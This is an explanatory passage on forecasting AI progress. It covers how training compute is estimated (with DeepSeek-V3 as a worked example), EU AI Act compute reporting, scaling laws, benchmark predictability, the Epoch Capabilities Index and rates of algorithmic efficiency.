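Most models use less training compute than the largest run of the year in which they are released. A forecaster who assumed that every new model would follow the frontier trend would repeatedly find that models used less compute than predicted. Forecasts of how many models will exceed a given level of compute help because they describe the whole range of training runs.

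In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) began with the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

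Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> (45 to 148). When they wrote, in April 2025, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and 2 above the higher one. They also expected 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. So a lab can release a model that is widely considered frontier after using a fifth of the compute that the largest run took.

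Epoch AI projected the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then drew the sizes of other runs from the historical distribution of sizes relative to the largest. It estimated that there would be about 10 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. When Epoch AI tested a simpler version of this method on data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across the four highest compute thresholds.

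Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They will also be harder to check if labs stop publishing the figures needed to place a model above or below the line.

### Two ways to calculate compute after a release

Sometimes a developer simply states its training compute. Otherwise, the best method is to count operations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That gives six operations per parameter for each token of training:

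compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network.

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips average over the run. It never reaches 100%, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI says 30–50% is typical for large runs. It prefers to count operations when it can, since the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilization.

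Estimating training compute can involve a lot of guessing, as it did for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported only that training took about 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used 16-bit arithmetic and that utilization was 30%. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the estimate was 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. At 50% utilization, it would be 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

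A compute estimate can also be off by a factor of two if it overlooks how a source counts operations. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, and Epoch AI doubles those figures to match the way chipmakers state speeds.

### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024, for outsiders to use both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.) Counting operations gives

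6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The true count is probably a little higher, because the formula leaves out a small extra module trained to predict more than one token ahead and some of the computation used to compare tokens with one another.

For the hardware method, the report gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, or 9.59 × 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Dividing 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> by that figure gives a utilization of about 35%, well within the usual range.

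If DeepSeek had published only the GPU-hours, an analyst who assumed 30–50% utilization would have estimated between 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The two methods therefore agree to within about 45%.

Agreement matters because the methods use different inputs, and a large error in one input would usually produce an implausible utilization. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 18 times too much and would require the chips to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak. If DeepSeek had trained on three times as many tokens as it reported, the same hours would imply 104% of that peak. If it had used three times as many hours, utilization would be 12%, which would be strangely low for a team that worked hard on speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's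 Joint Research Centre, lists this kind of agreement among the ways a regulator could verify the compute a developer declares.

The comparison wouldn't reveal that a developer had halved both its reported tokens and its reported hours, because utilization would still be 35%. It also wouldn't reveal a training run that the developer left out altogether. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes later training stages, which added about 5%, but excludes earlier research and experiments.

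### How 8-bit arithmetic changes the utilization

The 35% utilization is measured against a 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise than 16-bit numbers and quicker to multiply. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's utilization was 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Neither percentage is exact, because DeepSeek kept parts of the calculation, including attention (comparing tokens with one another), at higher precision. If 8-bit arithmetic handled four-fifths of the operations, for example, each chip's peak for that mix would be about 1,650 trillion operations a second, and utilization would be about 21%.

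The operation count is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> whichever peak is used, but an estimate made from chip-hours alone depends heavily on the choice. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 16% too high. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than twice the real figure. An analyst who learns that a lab has switched to 8-bit arithmetic should therefore both raise the peak speed and lower the assumed utilization.

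Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An analyst who follows this convention will count the speedup from 8-bit arithmetic as more compute per chip-hour, not as higher algorithmic efficiency. That is reasonable if 8-bit operations are about as useful as 16-bit ones, and for DeepSeek they seem to have been. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. An analyst who measured efficiency per dollar instead would count the speedup as an efficiency gain and credit it to DeepSeek's engineers.

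### Indirect signs

For most leading models, the developer publishes neither parameters and tokens nor chips and hours, so analysts have to argue from indirect signs.

Price and speed are clues to a model's size. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a cheap, fast model probably has fewer active parameters than a slow, expensive one. But the price includes an unknown profit margin, and speed depends on the chips and on how many users share them. Neither shows how many tokens the developer trained the model on. An analyst who correctly guessed DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters but assumed 5 trillion training tokens would have underestimated its training compute by a factor of three.

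Company filings, power capacity and satellite images of data centers show how much hardware a lab has. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combines such disclosures with financial filings and analysts' estimates to estimate how many chips a lab has. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is fairly narrow, from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

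The larger unknown is how much of that fleet went into one model. If OpenAI used 5% of it for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run would be 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With 25% of the fleet, it would be 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Labs also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and they rarely disclose the split. A published cluster size is more informative when the developer says which cluster trained the model and for how long.

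### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades, each with a 90% interval:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3. Epoch AI uses it when the developer reported the details, or when only a routine assumption such as utilization is missing.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. One example is MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100. They didn't report the arithmetic precision, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.
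- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in this group, because Epoch AI worked from secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. The estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that fitted the growth trend so well could therefore be far off.

The grades are coarse. Each one covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is most uncertain, so it can overstate the uncertainty about compute. DeepSeek-V3's compute, for example, is surely known to well within a factor of three.

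Even so, the intervals are wide compared with what a forecaster wants to measure. If a model took three times as much compute as the analyst believes, its methods will look three times as efficient as they are. That error equals a year of progress at the threefold annual improvement in efficiency used earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, so the table also shows the equivalent for those rates. In the worked example, an analyst's estimate with a 90% interval of about ±1.8× led to a split of 3.3× for compute and 1.2× for efficiency. The table's last column shows what the split would have been if that estimate had been as uncertain as each grade.

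| Grade | 90% interval | Years of progress at 3× a year | Years at 6× and at 2× a year | Split between compute and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 1.0 | 0.6 and 1.6 | 2.9× and 1.4× |
| Likely | ±10× | 2.1 | 1.3 and 3.3 | 2.7× and 1.5× |
| Speculative | ±31× | 3.1 | 1.9 and 5.0 | 2.6× and 1.5× |

The forecaster settled on a split of 2.6× and 1.5× from the scores alone, before hearing from the analyst. A "speculative" estimate from the analyst doesn't change that split, and a "likely" one barely changes it. The forecaster would learn something from a "confident" estimate, but not enough to say whether the lab's methods were better than expected.

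Averaging over many releases reduces the error in the average efficiency surprise if the errors in the compute estimates are independent. With ten "confident" estimates, the standard error from this source falls to a factor of about 1.2. Averaging does not reduce errors that the estimates share. If analysts assume 40% utilization for every lab and the real figure has dropped to 25%, they will overestimate every lab's compute, and the industry's methods will look less efficient than they are.

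### Estimates that assume the answer

Some published figures for training compute are estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses this method when it knows little about a model's design, data or hardware. It collects models with known compute, fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. Where possible, it combines the result with other evidence about the developer's resources. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

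These estimates can't be used to measure an efficiency surprise, because they infer compute from a test score by assuming typical efficiency. Suppose that models of typical efficiency score 70% on some test when trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that a lab with unusually good methods reaches 70% with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The lab doesn't disclose its compute, so an analyst infers 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from the score. The expected score at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is 70%, so the analyst calculates an efficiency surprise of zero. The result would also be zero if the lab had used poor methods and needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach 70%.

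Including other evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the analyst averages the curve's estimate with a correct hardware estimate of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, giving them equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the result is 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The lab's real efficiency advantage of 3.3× then looks like 1.8×.

The same figures can also distort forecasts. Adding them to the data behind a scaling curve adds points that lie on the curve by construction, which makes compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. In the growth trend, they make improvements in methods look like growth in compute. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these entries from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so users can filter them out. A forecaster should check that field before using any estimate for a model whose developer disclosed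 nothing.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

Epoch AI observed in 2025 that frontier developers had been publishing fewer training details. Erben and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had released reasoning models, but that only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

Regulators in the European Union are entitled to more information. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety obligations. (A lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.) The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or learning that it will. Since labs plan large runs well ahead, the notice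 can come before training is finished.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers state their compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. They may count operations or use the hardware method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, as they do for Epoch AI.

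The Commission's total can still differ from six times parameters times tokens, because it covers nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities:

| Counts toward the EU total | Can be left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training stages | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
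| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one | Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from |
| | Testing the finished model |

If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. A forecaster who compares an EU figure with a forecast based on Epoch AI's database should therefore check that both cover the same stages of training.

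The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The threshold may change, since reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*).

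Outside forecasters still don't get the numbers, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. In the worked example, an estimate of 26.6 with a 90% interval of ±30% would have changed the split to 3.7× for compute and 1.1× for efficiency, which comes close to settling how much of the surprise came from each. DeepSeek-V3, whose compute anyone can calculate, used only about a third of the notification threshold.

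## What capability to expect from a given amount of compute

Once forecasters know roughly how much compute a developer used, they can estimate how capable the model should be. More compute lowers a model's error at predicting text, and a formula gives that drop fairly accurately. Lower error raises test scores, but by an amount that is much harder to predict.

### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. This is the same measure of surprise as in the joint forecast, except that researchers usually use natural logarithms. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of 7.4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

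In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, also introduced a larger model called Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by that name:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. DeepMind's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

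Those constants are now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly and conflicted with DeepMind's advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their confidence intervals were also so narrow that DeepMind would have needed hundreds of thousands of training runs to justify them. The DeepMind team later traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early.

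To predict loss from compute, one can combine the formula with the 20-to-1 ratio and the rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. With the corrected constants, the finite model adds 0.072 to the loss and the finite data adds 0.066, so L = 1.817 + 0.072 + 0.066 = 1.955. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute:

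| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.912 | 1.955 |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.801 | 1.878 |

In the corrected fit, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls from 0.138 to 0.061, or by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute.

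The two fits differ by less than 0.08 in the second row, but that gap corresponds to a 33-fold difference in compute. A model that used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reached a loss of 1.878 would match the corrected fit. The original fit predicts that loss at 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so anyone still using it would conclude that the lab's methods were 33 times less efficient than expected. Both fits also extrapolate far beyond the models they were based on, and they describe loss on DeepMind's text, divided into tokens in DeepMind's way, so another lab's loss on other text isn't comparable.

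### How well labs can predict their own loss

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the best-known test of predicting a model's loss from its training compute. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of training runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

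OpenAI had a big advantage over an outside forecaster. It trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, so it didn't have to allow for progress in methods when fitting the curve, and it knew the compute of every run.

Labs have recently begun to publish more about their models' losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss to compare developers and released OpenAI's figures. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

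The OpenAI figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold acceleration could reflect a surprising gain in efficiency, but loss would also have fallen faster if OpenAI had started training with far more compute. Because the paper's chart plots loss against release date, distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the compute used for each of the 13 models.

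Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. In this later stage of training, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, so two models with the same pretraining loss can get quite different test scores.

### Why scores are harder to predict

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. If a model raises its probability for the right token from 5% to 10%, its loss on that token falls, even if it would still give the wrong answer. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so this improvement would not raise its score on them.

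*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that steady improvement on single tokens can look like a long period of failure followed by sudden success when only a fully correct answer earns credit. If answers are ten tokens long, a model that gets each token right half the time answers about 0.1% of questions correctly. At 80% per token the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%.

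Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, but the model's choice also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Two models could each give the right answer a 40% chance. The first spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong answers and gets the question right, while the second puts 50% on one wrong answer and gets it wrong.

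OpenAI also had some success predicting scores. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the hardest problems and sorted the others into groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The most useful error figures for outsiders come from David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Owen used results from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute, and tested how well curves fitted to smaller models predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute. The mean error was about 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, which averages many difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

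If a tenfold increase in compute normally raises a score by 20 points, an error of 6 points is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. An error of 18 points is equivalent to a factor of eight, which is far too large for measuring an efficiency surprise. Later work also found performance on single tasks hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the shape of the scaling curve.

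Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto took a more promising approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They compared about 100 models that other people had already released, instead of training small ones themselves. Three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, and the first alone explained about 80%. Within a family of models built the same way, capability on these dimensions rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Scores on harder tests followed S-shaped curves as capability rose, regularly enough to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks.

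This is close to what a forecaster needs, because the slope of a model family's line shows how much capability rises with compute, and the line's height shows how efficient the family's methods are.

### Forecasts recorded against scale

Lukas Finnveden made forecasts of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had just published benchmark results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the maximum score. Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates.

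OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was wasteful for the small ones, so their sizes were a poor measure of what a given amount of compute could achieve. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss, and used a scaling law that OpenAI had published in 2020 to find the compute that would produce each loss. He drew straight lines and S-curves through the scores. He thought the straight lines would overestimate scores above about 90%, and that the S-curves were the better median guess but more likely to be too low than too high.

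None of these forecasts has a date. The same point on the graph would apply whether a lab trained a model ten times larger in 2021 or in 2024, so a wrong guess about budgets couldn't make the forecasts look wrong. It could make Brundage's Atari forecast look wrong.

Keeping the two steps separate also made the forecasts easy to correct. When the Chinchilla results showed that labs could reach a given loss with much less compute than the 2020 law implied, Finnveden could redraw the compute axis and keep the link between loss and scores. Finnveden later added Google's PaLM to the graphs, then PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. By then, Google and OpenAI had stopped publishing the sizes of their leading models, so anyone plotting them by scale had to estimate their positions. The link between loss and scores becomes less reliable when reinforcement learning raises scores without changing the pretraining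 loss.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Averages are more predictable than single tasks, so it makes sense to forecast an average. But an average over a fixed set of benchmarks would soon stop rising. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* solves this by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

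expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

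The computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models released between the oldest and the newest have scores on both the older, easier tests and the newer, harder ones, and these overlaps put old and new models on one scale.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's continuously updated version, therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

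The index uses only benchmark scores, which helps a great deal in measuring surprises. If the fit assumed that models with more compute were more capable, it would pull the capability estimate for an unusually efficient model down toward the expected value and understate the efficiency surprise.

A single capability score can't describe every model well. In the original paper, Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A lab that shifts its effort toward subjects the benchmarks cover heavily, such as mathematics, could raise its models' scores on the index without making them more capable overall.

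### The Bayesian version of the index

Until November 2026, Epoch AI calculated a single best fit and estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a method that estimates probability distributions for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. A model's ECI is now the average of its capability distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

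The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so scores on noisier benchmarks move a model's ECI less. It estimates everything together, so users can compare two models directly. Even if their intervals overlap, one model may still be very likely to be better, because some of the uncertainty, such as the difficulty of a benchmark they both took, affects both in the same way.

The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and models far from them tend to have wider intervals. In September 2026, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1 (149.6) in the older version, which used the same two fixed points, was 2.3 points wide. The interval was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 (162.5) and 17.8 points wide for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (96.0).

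Perfect scores cause a more technical problem, because an S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, this puts the model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. A model's other scores should limit the effect, but the choice still matters, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* two weeks after the change.

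### Reading off an expectation

To get from compute to an expected ECI, a forecaster needs a slope, a reference model and an allowance for progress in methods.

Meta's Llama models are useful for estimating the slope because Meta published their parameter and training token counts. A line through each family's September 2026 scores from Epoch AI rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first LLaMA family, about 13 for Llama 2 and about 8 for Llama 3.1. The slopes average 11, with a standard deviation of 2.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a lower slope for Llama 3.1 but found no explanation for it.

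For the reference, take the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024. It used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and scored 129. Suppose that another lab releases a model in July 2025 and discloses ten times as much compute. If efficiency triples each year, a year's progress is worth 0.48 of a tenfold increase in compute, or 0.48 × 11 = 5 points. The expected ECI is

129 + 11 + 5 = 145

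A prediction interval must cover where one new model may fall, so it includes the differences between individual models as well as the uncertainty about the line. The efficiency figure below is 11 times the standard deviation of 0.2 from the worked example.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Slope of the line, over 1.48 tenfold increases | 3.8 |
| Efficiency of the lab's methods at that date | 2.2 |
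| Score of the reference model | 1.9 |
| Score of the new model | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.9 |

The variances add as before, and multiplying the total standard deviation by 1.645 gives a 90% interval of ±8 points, from 137 to 153. Eight points correspond to about a fivefold difference in effective compute, so the lab's methods would have to be more than five times as efficient as expected to push the score above 153.

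Most of that width comes from the slope, and a better-chosen reference model can shrink it. If the reference model had used the same compute a year earlier, the slope would apply only to the 0.48 for progress in methods, and the interval would shrink to ±5.5 points, or a factor of about three.

Even ±8 is probably too narrow, because the line is based on only three model families and may flatten at the top. Between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the score rose by only 3.5 points for six times the compute, a slope of 4.5 points per tenfold increase. With that slope, the expected score would be about 136, just below the interval. But the scores of those two models are uncertain by several points, so the apparent flattening could easily be noise.

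### Allowing for expected progress

Leaving out the 5 points for better methods would have lowered the expectation to 140. An ordinary model scoring 145 would then look three times as efficient as expected, and after another year without an adjustment, an ordinary model would look nine times as efficient. Anyone who uses a curve fitted to older models has to raise it by the progress people already expected, or even ordinary new models will look surprisingly efficient.

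Fitting one line through models from different years doesn't solve this, because newer models have tended to use both more compute and better methods, and the line's slope includes the gains from both. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the same assumptions give 7.7 points a year from compute and 5.2 from efficiency. A line through the frontier models would therefore rise by 12.9 points for each fivefold increase in compute, or 18.5 for each tenfold. If a lab suddenly trained with ten times as much compute and the same methods, its model would gain only 11 points and seem disappointing compared with the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this by estimating the slope only from models that share the same algorithms and data.

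Expected progress sometimes changes. That paper's extrapolation of the frontier trend from September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because labs had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning.

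Epoch AI also publishes 90% prediction intervals for that trend, but these depend on release date, not compute. For November 12, 2026, the trend was 168 and the interval ran from 164.5 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that month that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the upper edge of the interval. The comparison is rough because the interval comes from the older version of the index. The score is still good evidence that the model was stronger than the trend implied for its date. But the trend includes years of growth in both compute and efficiency, so a high score can't show which of the two was higher than usual.

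### Ceilings, contamination and sudden gains

Near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 52% takes 0.4 ECI points, or about 8% more effective compute if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 11 points. Going from 96% to 98% takes 3.4 points, or about double the effective compute. A forecaster who expected 96% and saw 98% might reasonably consider the forecast good, even though the model had about twice the expected effective compute.

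Measurement noise makes high scores even less informative. If repeated measurements of a 50% score on that benchmark would vary by 5 percentage points, the score gives the model's capability to within about 1 ECI point. In the Bayesian version of the index, the expected noise shrinks near 100%, but the curve flattens faster, so a score of 95% gives capability to within about 2 points, and 99% to within about 5. Many benchmarks also contain questions with wrong answer keys, which puts the real ceiling below 100%.

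New, very difficult benchmarks have the same problem at the low end of the score range. When every model scores close to zero, the data hardly show how difficult the test is, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, the first model to do well on one of them may look more capable than it is.

Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Contamination raises the score without adding compute, so it looks like better methods. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured it by testing models on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time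 did about as well on both sets.

Training a model for a type of test is harder to detect, and it isn't cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared older and newer models trained with similar compute. The newer models did better on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples before testing, the advantage largely disappeared. For those two benchmarks, much of what looked like higher efficiency was preparation for the test. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this could inflate some ECI scores. Its own tests and independent leaderboards help against developers who publish only their best results, but not against those who train for the benchmarks.

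Finally, some abilities appear suddenly. Finnveden's graphs showed no progress at first on arithmetic and unscrambling words, then very fast progress. He suspected that narrow tasks like these become easy once a model has learned the trick. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of three-digit addition problems right, while the 175-billion-parameter model got about 80%. OpenAI used the same methods for both models and about 13 times as much compute for the larger one, but anyone who had forecast only that task would have suspected a breakthrough in methods.

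## How fast efficiency was already expected to improve

The expected ECI of 145 in the last example included 5 points for a year of better methods, assuming that efficiency triples each year. The expected score would be 143 if efficiency only doubled, 149 if it rose sixfold, and 151 if it rose tenfold. If a model scored 149, a forecaster who assumed tripling would conclude that it was twice as efficient as expected, while one who assumed a sixfold rise would have expected that score.

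Published estimates of efficiency improvement range from about 2× to 60× a year. Some of that spread comes from limited data, but the studies also measure different things.

### Estimates from past models

Forecasters have often started from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. The paper fits a scaling law in which parameters and training data become more effective by a constant percentage each year. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, nearly a threefold drop each year. With updated data, the 95% interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly drop of between 64× and 1.5×. The result covers only pretraining.

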